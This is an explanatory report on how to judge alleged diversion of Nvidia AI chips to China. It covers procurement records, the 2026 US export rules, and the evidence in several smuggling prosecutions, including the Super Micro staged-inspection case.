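# Fabricated Procurement Trails Alleging Diversion of AI Accelerators

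## The records a chip sale leaves, and the ways they can be untrue

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, and buyers usually get them inside servers, often eight to a machine. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China and to other countries under a US arms embargo. The restrictions have led to smuggling, prosecutions of smugglers, and accusations that certain buyers have chips they should not have.

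Some accusations of chip diversion come with no public documents. *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline, reports that in October 2026 The New York Times cited unnamed sources for a suspicion that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had steered Nvidia chips to China. Other accusations come with a procurement trail, meaning the orders, invoices and shipping records for a purchase and its delivery. Somebody who fabricates a trail assembles such records to suggest an acquisition that never happened, or that a different party made. To tell a fabricated trail from a real one, it helps to know first which records an honest sale produces and who holds them.

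### One order, from chip designer to data centre

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia wants 100 servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips in each, 800 chips in all. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a guide for US policymakers, describes several ways to buy them. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and the rest go through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors, of which the main ones are TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the end customer. They sell to resellers, which are mostly small firms scattered across the world.

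Suppose the Malaysian company buys through intermediaries. It sends a purchase order to a reseller, the reseller orders from a distributor, the distributor from a server builder, and the builder from Nvidia. One delivery then produces four purchase orders and four invoices, with different dates and prices, and each firm holds only the papers it exchanged with the firms it dealt with directly. Nvidia may never see the Malaysian company's order. The end-user certificate is meant to fill that gap. In it, the final customer states who will use the goods and promises not to pass them on.

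The builder then packs the servers and lists their serial numbers. A freight forwarder, the firm that arranges transport, books a flight. Before departure, the exporter or the forwarder submits an export filing to the US government. The airline carries the crates, the importer declares them to Malaysian customs, warehouse staff sign for them, and banks transfer the money.

| Document | Who issues it | Who else holds a copy or a matching entry |
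|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Each buyer in the chain | The seller one step up |
| Commercial invoice | Each seller in the chain | The buyer one step down; customs, for the sale that crosses a border |
| End-user certificate | The end user, by signature | The sellers; the licensing authority, if the sale needs a licence |
| Packing list with serial numbers | The server builder | The forwarder and the receiver |
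| Export filing | The exporter or its forwarder | Three US agencies: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Census Bureau, and Customs and Border Protection |
| Air waybill (by sea, bill of lading) | The carrier or the forwarder | The sender and the receiver |
| Manifest, the list of all cargo aboard | The carrier | Customs authorities |
| Import declaration | The importer or its customs broker | Customs in the importing country |
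| Receiving log | The warehouse or data centre | Often nobody |
| Bank transfer | The buyer's bank | The seller's bank and any bank in between |
| Company registration | The national registry, on the company's own filing | Anyone, where the registry is public |

The right-hand column matters most for judging an accusation. A purchase order in a leaked folder is weak evidence until somebody finds the same order in the seller's books. The best confirmation is a record that whoever made the trail could not have written or altered.

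When the US government's electronic system accepts an export filing, it returns a transaction number as proof. A reporter who receives a trail with such a number on it cannot look it up, because the filings are closed to the public for commercial and national-security reasons.

Records also become sparser the farther chips get from the United States. Avellar and Grunewald think it may be impractical to track chips once a foreign company owns them, unless that company's government cooperates, because tracking requires access to private records and perhaps a site visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, has quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, but these figures show past shipments rather than what a building holds today. Record-keeping rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory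 logs, though data centres with a special pre-approved status must keep them and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald propose checking a random sample of chips in two passes. An auditor first compares the licence, the export filing, the invoice, the purchase order and the end-user statement, looking for any party, quantity or destination that the licence did not allow. In the second pass, called reconciliation, the auditor compares the licence application with records held by others: the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving reports. They rate its effectiveness as low because people can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies, so used alone it would probably work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

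### Four ways for a paper to mislead

"Fake papers" can mean at least four different things, and a check that catches one may miss the rest.

Suppose a newspaper receives an invoice for the 100 servers on a server builder's letterhead, but the builder never wrote it. That invoice is a forgery. A genuine invoice for 10 servers also becomes a forgery if somebody changes the quantity to 100. The builder can settle the matter by checking its own ledger, if it is willing to look and people trust its answer.

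The ledger does not help detect a false document, which comes from its named author but contains an untruth. Federal prosecutors in Tampa allege that a firm called Janford Realtor served as the buyer of graphics processors bound for China and had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A purchase order from such a firm would be authentic, and the seller would truthfully confirm receiving it, but the order would misstate who wanted the goods.

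Sale documents can also be accurate in every line but describe a sale that fell through. The Malaysian company might place its order, sign its certificate, receive an invoice and then fail to raise the money. If someone presents those documents without the cancellation, a reader may think the company received 800 chips that in fact never left the factory. Forensic tests won't reveal the omission, because the documents are genuine.

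An accusation can also name the wrong buyer for a real delivery of real chips. For example, servers may have reached Malaysia, where a private company runs them, but an accuser presents the sale documents as evidence that a foreign defence ministry bought them, citing only a similar company name or a shared director. The carrier, customs and the banks will all confirm the shipment. Those confirmations may make an investigator more convinced of the accusation, even though nobody disputes that the shipment took place.

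### Hiding a diversion and inventing one

Diversion means moving goods to a user or country other than the one declared or allowed. EconoTimes summarises five US prosecutions, with 14 defendants in total, over papers and labels that allegedly hid it. In a Los Angeles case, shipments left the United States marked for Malaysia or Singapore, with paperwork that appeared valid. In Houston, prosecutors allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a warehouse with labels for SANDKYAN, a brand that does not exist. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors were shown dummy servers in place of the real ones. The chips existed in all of these cases, and the aim was to make a forbidden trade look ordinary. A fabricated trail is instead meant to suggest that a forbidden trade took place when the trade was ordinary or never happened.

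The difference changes which checks work. In a hidden diversion, most of the outside records are genuine, because an airline did fly the crates and customs did log them. Someone entered a false destination or user near the start, and everyone further along copied it in good faith. Comparing the records with one another will tend to miss the false entry, but visiting the declared address to count the servers will expose it.

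An invented trail tends to fail when it is checked against other parties' records. The documents may be flawless, since one person could have written them all, but the airline has no such waybill, customs has no such declaration and the seller's bank never received the money. To pass the check, the forger would need a matching entry in each of their records. Avellar and Grunewald give document checks a low rating for detecting export violations, but the same checks are probably more effective against an invented purchase. This advantage does not extend to a real shipment attributed to the wrong party, because the entries do exist.

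A missing record is weaker evidence of fabrication than it looks, because real smugglers leave gaps too. If the Houston allegations are right, a search of shipping records for Nvidia equipment could have found nothing even though the diversion was real. The holder of the record may also be a party to the dispute. When Washington makes the accusation, an export filing that only Washington can read will not persuade the accused state, however sound it is.

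The prosecutions are also a poor guide to how often people fabricate diversions, because a smuggling case starts from goods that somebody moved or tried to move. If a forger framed a government and no chips moved, there would be no smuggler to charge. The forgery would more likely surface in a dispute between states, as the forged papers about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger did in 2003.

### What an accusation has to prove

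A claim that a state has obtained forbidden chips is really five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The chips existed. Serial numbers are the natural evidence, because the companies that made the chips and servers can look them up.
2. They left the seller. An order or an invoice does not show this. An export filing and a waybill come much closer.
3. They arrived. This takes an import declaration or a receiving log, or better, somebody who has seen the machines. A waybill shows where the crates were meant to go.
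4. The state controlled them. Delivery to a company in a country is not delivery to its government.
5. The quantity, or the sale itself, broke a limit that applied on that date.

Investigators can establish the first three claims with shipping records and patience. Control is harder to prove. US export rules depend largely on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not on whether a ministry gives it orders. A prosecutor can therefore prove a violation without proving anything about a government, and a headline saying that "China" obtained the chips goes beyond the verdict. Proving government control takes ownership records, a contract with a state body, or evidence of whose work the machines are doing. The suspicion about Megaspeed, as the timeline describes it, involves a destination country but no named holder, so the fourth claim has not yet been made.

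Renting complicates control further, because a customer in one country can run its models on servers in another without ever owning or handling a chip. An accuser needs to say whether the charge is possession or use, since different records are relevant to each and, until recently, different laws applied.

### The limits now in force

The fifth claim depends on US rules that changed several times in 2026. These rules bind people who sell, ship or pass on chips, but do not limit how many a foreign state may own. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and may not avoid knowledge by declining to look. Foreign resellers are also liable, under the principle that "the law follows the goods".

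Since November 2023, the US has required a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that this covers their subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to the trade-law note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If the Malaysian company has a Chinese parent, its order has needed a licence all along.

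A genuine trail that ends with H200s in China may show a legal sale. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review for China and Macau. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States receive for use there. An accuser would therefore have to show that the seller had no licence or broke its terms.

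The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Among other things, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the required reports are made. The imaginary order now needs a licence unless the Malaysian company qualifies for that exemption. Before the rule, shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not need a licence, according to prosecutors in the case of the Los Angeles shipments. Whether a waybill is evidence of anything can therefore depend on its date. For November 2026, even the date may not be enough, because some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period.

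Another part, on renting, applies when a seller, or anyone passing the chips on, has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", counted across linked data centres. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. The Malaysian order of 800 would exceed the threshold if a Chinese company rented them all.

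The control also applies to a data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts for users of shops and social media. The rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change again.

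The law firm Wiley takes the view, in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that before November US controls did not bar data centres from renting out remote access to computing. It traces this to an opinion the Bureau issued in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. The new rule contains statements about the legality of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. An accusation based on computing rented in 2025, for example, could be accurate in every fact and still not show that anyone broke the rules.

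Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. A forged trail that runs through Thailand could therefore do Thailand real damage, even if the forger was targeting someone else.

No treaty yet limits how many AI chips a state may hold. Such limits have only been proposed, and Avellar and Grunewald write that international AI agreements may become necessary. One unlicensed shipment is a violation under today's rules, but if holdings were capped, an accuser would need a total for everything the state already held, and the disputed shipment would matter only if it took that total over the limit.

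## Front companies and false end users in US smuggling prosecutions

Since August 2025, US prosecutors have announced several cases alleging that people bought Nvidia chips in one name and sent them to China for someone else. The charging papers help in judging a disputed procurement trail because they often put a false document next to the record that contradicted it. Some are indictments, which a grand jury approves, and others are criminal complaints, in which an investigator swears to enough facts to justify an arrest. Neither is a finding of guilt. One Houston buyer and his company have pleaded guilty, but most of the other facts are still allegations.

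### A property firm that bought chips

Janford Realtor, the Tampa firm with no completed property deals, is a clear example of a front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden buyer. Agents arrested four people in November 2025, and the Justice Department (2025) accused them of falsifying paperwork, creating fake contracts and misleading US authorities.

The indictment describes two completed shipments of about 400 Nvidia A100s between October 2024 and January 2025, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one containing ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and the other containing 50 H200s, a newer chip than the A100. The route allegedly ran through Malaysia and Thailand, and the defendants received more than $3.8 million by wire from China.

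Anyone could have noticed that a property firm was buying supercomputers, but this is weak evidence on its own because firms change their line of work without changing their names. It also wouldn't distinguish a real trail from a fabricated one, since somebody inventing a purchase would have good reason to name an empty company with no staff to deny the story. The wire transfers are stronger evidence because the banks that logged them had no part in writing the contracts. In December 2026, EconoTimes still described Janford's role as an allegation.

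### Who paid, and who was supposed to receive

The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 shipments by ALX Solutions, a company in El Monte, California, to shipping and freight-forwarding firms in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX received payments from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one of them in January 2024, but none from the firms that the paperwork named as recipients.

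The lack of payment from any receiver across 21 shipments is hard to explain innocently, although a parent company may pay for its subsidiary and a forwarder may take in goods for a customer. Investigators also say that ALX falsely labelled a December 2024 shipment, which contained chips that needed a licence for China. Agents seized phones from Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company, and found messages about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia. The two were arrested in August 2025, and their arraignment was set for that September.

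In a case like this, an investigator testing a disputed trail who searched only for a transfer from the named receiver in Singapore would find nothing, and might wrongly conclude that somebody had invented the sale. He needs to see every payment the seller received in that period, whoever sent it.

The payments looked more plausible in the case of Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer in City of Industry, California. Agents arrested him on 1 October 2026, and the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) puts the value of the servers involved at more than $300 million. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia between January and October 2024. Payments from Malaysia are consistent with papers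 that show goods going there, but a shipping company has little use for $176 million worth of AI servers.

According to the indictment, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million in January 2024, and they were shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026) reports that the packing list indicated that the servers held controlled chips, so that document was apparently accurate. The false documents were the ones given to US manufacturers about who would use the servers and where. In March 2024 an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer based in China. That email is strong evidence if it is in the official's own mailbox, but much weaker if the only copy is a printout from an accuser.

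The case also shows how an accusation can go beyond its evidence. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to the Chinese government, but the order that prosecutors describe ends with a "China-based buyer". Showing that the government controlled that buyer would require separate evidence. Lui faces one count each of export-control conspiracy, smuggling and money-laundering conspiracy.

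### Operation Gatekeeper in Houston

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. They had received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026.

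The Wire China used court records to trace Hsu's dealings with Lenovo, a computer maker that sells Nvidia hardware. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The courier's records show that the goods were collected in North Carolina in November, taken to New York, then flown to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Lenovo has called the deal a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his paperwork. Click2Houston (2025) adds that Hsu wrote false end-user certifications and gave vacant office suites as business addresses. A visit to those offices would have raised the alarm even without the courier's records.

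The buyer behind the next order was Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards holding 2,400 chips. He told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand, but the matching payments tie the order to Hong Kong. Commerce Department agents detained the first shipment in Atlanta that February.

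Fortune Global's ownership is less clear. On paper it belongs to Wang Lei. The Wire China found that its website was set up with an email address at Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that a supplier had called Fortune Global a Shengda subsidiary in a regulatory filing. These findings suggest a link, but no shareholding connects the two companies.

The size of the scheme depends on what one counts. Hsu first agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips for around $160 million, and the Justice Department uses the same sum for what he and others exported or attempted to export. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), an agent's sworn statement against another defendant, Fanyue Gong, puts actual purchases at $60 million or more. Treating the first agreement as a delivery record would overstate how many chips reached China, because agents stopped some on the way and Hsu may never have bought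 others.

After Atlanta, the chips went through warehouses around New York. Gong allegedly hired the workers who covered Nvidia's name with SANDKYAN labels, and the export filings listed the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers". The labels and filings both hid what was in the boxes, so comparing them would have revealed little. The contradicting evidence came from a representative of the warehouse company, who had seen and photographed products marked Nvidia, and an undercover agent, who watched the relabelling on 12 May 2025. Covering Katy reports that agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day.

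The group then allegedly began inventing a history for the goods. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), the sworn statement against Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, describes plans to give the Commerce Department a false "compliance back-story" so that it would release the detained equipment. Such papers would date from after the detention but describe events before it, so an investigator can test them by establishing when the files were created, even if every name and quantity agrees. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, and in June 2026 the judge delayed the trial.

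### Two large orders that delivered nothing

Tommy Shad English of Atlanta, Matthew Kelly of New York state and Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong allegedly tried to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. Both of their known orders failed. Someone who held only the papers for those orders could sincerely believe that thousands of chips had reached Thailand, although nobody made up the papers to frame a state.

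According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, English claimed to be acting for a Thai company when he ordered 750 servers from a California server builder for about $170 million in October 2023. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. English signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country under the stricter rules. In January 2024 he paid the builder more than $20 million.

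The sale began to fail when English, with a compliance review approaching, asked the builder to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread. The builder replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. In early February, the chip maker tried to verify the Thai end user and could not.

According to the charging papers described in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, an anonymous tipster sent the Commerce Department screenshots of the emails early in 2024, and the builder put the order on hold and refunded the payment after the chip maker's staff voiced their suspicions. CRN says the chip maker is probably Nvidia and the builder is probably Super Micro. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro of wrongdoing in this case.

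English tried again in April 2024, in the name of a second Thai company. He signed an end-user certificate for 500 more servers, and that deal failed too. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers had received no chips from it.

Suppose a journalist had received both orders, both signed certificates and proof of the January payment, but nothing about the refund. The orders total 1,250 servers, 1,100 of them with restricted chips. At eight chips per server, that is 8,800 restricted chips.

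No chips were delivered, but several sensible checks would have supported the story. English did sign the certificates, and the builder did receive his orders. The bank would have confirmed a transfer of more than $20 million, which is normally good evidence that a sale is real. The arithmetic is also consistent, as CRN describes a purchase order of 29 December 2023 for 232 servers totaling $61,788,560, or exactly $266,330 each.

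The 232 servers seem to be part of the deal that began in October, so adding them to the 750 would probably count one purchase twice. CRN also reports the April request as 500 chips, while the Justice Department reports it as 500 servers. At eight chips per server, the two accounts differ by 3,500 chips.

The builder could have settled the matter by showing the hold and the refund in its books. The journalist could also have asked for serial numbers, an export filing or a waybill, since the orders and the payment do not even show that anyone built the servers.

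The failed check on the Thai end user was a good reason to stop the sale, but it does not show that the company was fake, because a small private company may not answer a stranger's questions. The Justice Department says that the three men used the names of Thai companies, but does not say whether those companies had agreed. If they had, the certificates were false documents, but if English signed without their authority, the certificates were closer to forgeries. In that case the Thai companies were victims, though an accusation based on the papers would have named them as the buyers.

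Much of the evidence about China comes from a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", which officers found on a phone they took from Kelly at Newark airport in February 2026. In June 2023 Kelly wrote that "they" needed details of English's company, its customers and its revenue, and English replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In March 2024 Zheng told Kelly to cut every mention of China from a message meant for possible partners. A defence lawyer could point to another message in the group, in which English asks for a written assurance that nothing illegal is going on.

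Nvidia says the case shows that its checks work. They did work here, partly because the buyers had included a Chinese company on the email thread. But about six months after the second Thai order, Hsu obtained 60 baseboards from Lenovo by naming a false end user.

Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later. The Justice Department describes the charges as criminal complaints, which come before an indictment, although CRN calls them an indictment. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

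### A reported ruling that excluded evidence

EconoTimes reports that one of the five prosecutions it covers includes a "decision excluding key evidence", but it does not name the case, the court or the evidence. Its article is therefore not evidence for or against any particular document.

Whether an excluded invoice casts doubt on a procurement trail depends on why the court excluded it. A court may exclude a genuine invoice because agents found it in an unlawful search. If the court excludes an invoice because nobody could show who wrote it, that does bear on whether the trail is real. A headline saying that a judge "threw out" the papers could describe either case.

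The public dispute about evidence in the Houston case concerned the disclosure of records about what the government's policy was. Judge Kenneth Hoyt had ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications about China policy. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial*, the order in effect treated the president as part of the prosecution team. The article also quotes a former Justice Department supervisor, who suggested that a Commerce Department licensing officer could testify that the president's remarks had not changed the policy in force at the time. In June 2026 Hoyt reversed himself and decided that prosecutors had met their obligations without those records, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The reversal did not remove any shipping or purchase record from the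 case.

### Which record exposed which document

| Case | Untrue document or statement | Record that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | Purchases in the name of a property firm | No completed property deals; wire transfers from China |
| ALX Solutions | Shipments to forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia | Payments from Hong Kong and China; messages on seized phones |
| Lui | Papers naming permitted end users and destinations | Email telling a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone on to China |
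| Hao Global, first order | Statement that the end user was in the United States | Courier's route to Singapore and Hong Kong |
| Hao Global, second order | Statement that the end user was a Thai AI company | Transfer from Hong Kong matching the deposit |
| SANDKYAN shipments | Export filings for "adapters" and similar goods | Warehouse photographs; an undercover agent; the goods themselves |
| English, Zheng and Kelly, first order | Certificate that the servers were not going to China | Email thread with a China-based company; messages on Kelly's phone |
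| English, Zheng and Kelly, second order | Certificate naming a second Thai company as end user | Messages on Kelly's phone |

### Schemes that nobody reported

Both the Houston warehouse investigation and the case against English, Zheng and Kelly drew on tips. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the Houston informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart". Schemes that nobody reports may never reach court, and their paperwork may look different from the documents in the table. Lennart Heim, an independent analyst, asked how many more networks like the Houston one exist, but that number can't be determined from the prosecutions.

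Charging papers also give only the prosecution's account. O'Neill writes that his statement shows only probable cause and leaves out much of what he and others know. The omitted material may not all support the charge. Prosecutors publicise arrests more than later steps in a case, and the latest reports on where several of these defendants' cases stand date from 2025 or the first half of 2026.

The investigators had powers that an international inspection body might lack. They searched a traveller's phone at an airport, sent an undercover agent into a warehouse and detained the goods. They also received a $1 million payment from the Houston group, which believed that thieves had taken its chips. An inspection body could not have read the "GPU Partnership" messages unless a government shared them, and the accused state might then say that the government had written them itself. The body would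 need much less access to check only whether the two Thai orders had delivered any chips, because it could find the hold and the refund in the server builder's books if the company agreed to open them.

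## Staged inspections and forged papers in the Super Micro and Taiwan cases

A seller's records can settle a dispute only if the people who kept them knew the truth and wrote it down. Prosecutors in two criminal cases from 2026 say this did not happen. New York prosecutors accuse a co-founder of Super Micro of selling servers to a company that passed them on to China, while his firm's compliance staff were shown replicas in a warehouse. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged employees of both Nvidia and Super Micro over servers that were supposed to go to a local data centre.

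One man has pleaded guilty in New York, and two of the Taiwanese defendants have confessed. The rest is still allegation.

### A customer that passed its servers on

The New York indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, names three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw sat on Super Micro's board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment identifies the buyer only as "Company-1", a company in Southeast Asia.

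According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at Company-1 to order servers, supposedly for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false documents naming Company-1 as the end user to get the sales approved inside Super Micro.

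*Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports from the indictment that Company-1 grew into Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in revenue. Over 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Such growth warrants some scrutiny, though many honest data-centre companies were also growing fast in those years.

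The $2.5 billion is the amount Company-1 bought, though headlines tend to treat it as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors put a figure on the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. They say that "massive quantities" went there over the whole scheme, and that may well include most of the $2.5 billion, but a claim about how many chips reached China would still need evidence for the other $2 billion. The Justice Department refers to customers in China without identifying any government body among them.

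The timing of the $510 million fits a motive to ship before new chip restrictions, which the US government announced in January 2025 and planned to start on 13 May. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A burst of shipments just before a deadline makes a trail only slightly more believable, because the deadline was public and a forger could have dated invoices to match.

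In another text, Liaw said he could ship "all your 512 x B200" by February. Gerut takes the number to mean chips, but if it meant servers, the total would be 4,096 chips. The second Thai order raises the same confusion between chips and servers.

### How the inspections went

Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments as Company-1's purchases grew, and it began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

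For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff. Super Micro planned a stricter audit for August 2025, and this time the defendants needed servers to show. The real ones had already gone to China, so Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun estimated the job would take about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse.

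Gerut writes that Super Micro's compliance worker was off site during the audit, "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. Sun reported to Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Liaw replied, "That's spectacular!" and was placing new orders within days.

It is unclear who did the counting. EconoTimes attributes the figure to Super Micro's compliance team but mentions one auditor who was away, so the auditor's colleagues may have been in the warehouse. If nobody from compliance was there, the figure came from the people under inspection.

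The figure of 2,107 servers means little until somebody establishes how many there should have been. If those were all the servers that $2.5 billion had bought, each would have cost nearly $1.2 million. In the Thai case, the servers in English's December 2023 purchase order cost $266,330 each. Newer models cost more, and Company-1 went on buying after August, but the gap is wide enough that the audit probably covered only part of its purchases. The number of replicas is also uncertain, since the Justice Department writes of "thousands" and Gerut of hundreds.

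In December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent its own officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Sun and another broker allegedly used some of the August replicas again, unboxing them, loosening and reattaching labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, and packing them back into Super Micro's boxes. Sun allegedly answered the officer's questions while posing as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm.

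By then the orders, end-user papers, leases, box labels, serial numbers and August count were all consistent. This was very weak evidence that they were genuine, because one small group had arranged all of them. It is unclear whether the December visit fooled the officer, since prosecutors describe only an attempt to pass the inspection.

### What exposed the scheme

Sun could choose what the officer would find in the boxes, but surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed the work with the hair dryer and recorded how the contents got there. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection, and the Justice Department has published stills from it.

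Prosecutors also have messages from encrypted apps in which the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers discussed how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to keep Super Micro's compliance team from finding out. Some are hard to explain innocently. In March 2025 the executive at Company-1 sent Liaw a news article about chip smugglers and wrote, "I'm very concerned Wally." That August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about more arrests, and he replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis.

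Neither the Justice Department nor *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, explains what first made investigators suspicious. The answer affects how far inspections in general can be trusted. If the December visit was routine and the officer noticed something, such visits can catch a well-prepared fraud. If somebody had already tipped off the government, the visit may have contributed only an opportunity for Sun to be filmed.

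The servers' packaging was a clue. Company-1 had supposedly bought them for its own use, and a company that spends this much on AI servers normally wants them running. Yet the replicas were in boxes in August, and so were some of the same ones in December. An inspector who switched on ten machines of his own choosing would have learned more than one who counted 2,107 boxes, because a replica doesn't draw power or run software. Proposals for better inspections build on this difference between replicas and working servers.

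Staging an inspection on this scale also leaves evidence. People built and sold the replicas, and the hundred workers who rode a bus to a warehouse know what they unpacked there. An investigator who suspects staging can look for such suppliers and witnesses without going near the servers. If a serious search finds none, the suspicion should weaken.

Rybicki, an outside lawyer, told Fortune (2026) of "serious compliance failures" and a "Potemkin warehouse" that the compliance team apparently did not detect. That criticism seems fair for August 2025, but the team had earlier placed holds on the shipments, and superiors or peers allegedly got those holds removed.

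### Where the New York case stands

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty in April 2026. Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts in Manhattan on Thursday 8 October, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Three of the counts match the March charges, and the fourth is conspiracy to obstruct justice. Sun cannot have entered the plea on 12 November, the date EconoTimes gives for the plea agreement, because Reuters had reported the plea a month earlier.

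Under the agreement, Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask for it. He is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, so he will probably still be awaiting sentence if he testifies against Liaw. The guilty plea is good evidence that the staging took place, but weaker evidence about what Liaw knew, since a witness in Sun's position has a reason to help prosecutors.

Liaw maintains that he is not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Reports of his trial date differ. Judge Edgardo Ramos first set the trial for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that it was moved in June to March 2027, after Liaw's lawyer said that Super Micro's response to a grand jury subpoena could contain material that would help the defence. EconoTimes wrote on 1 December that Liaw is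 due in court on 3 May 2027, without saying whether that is the trial. The court's docket, number 1:26-cr-00100, is the authoritative source for the date. Chang has not appeared in court.

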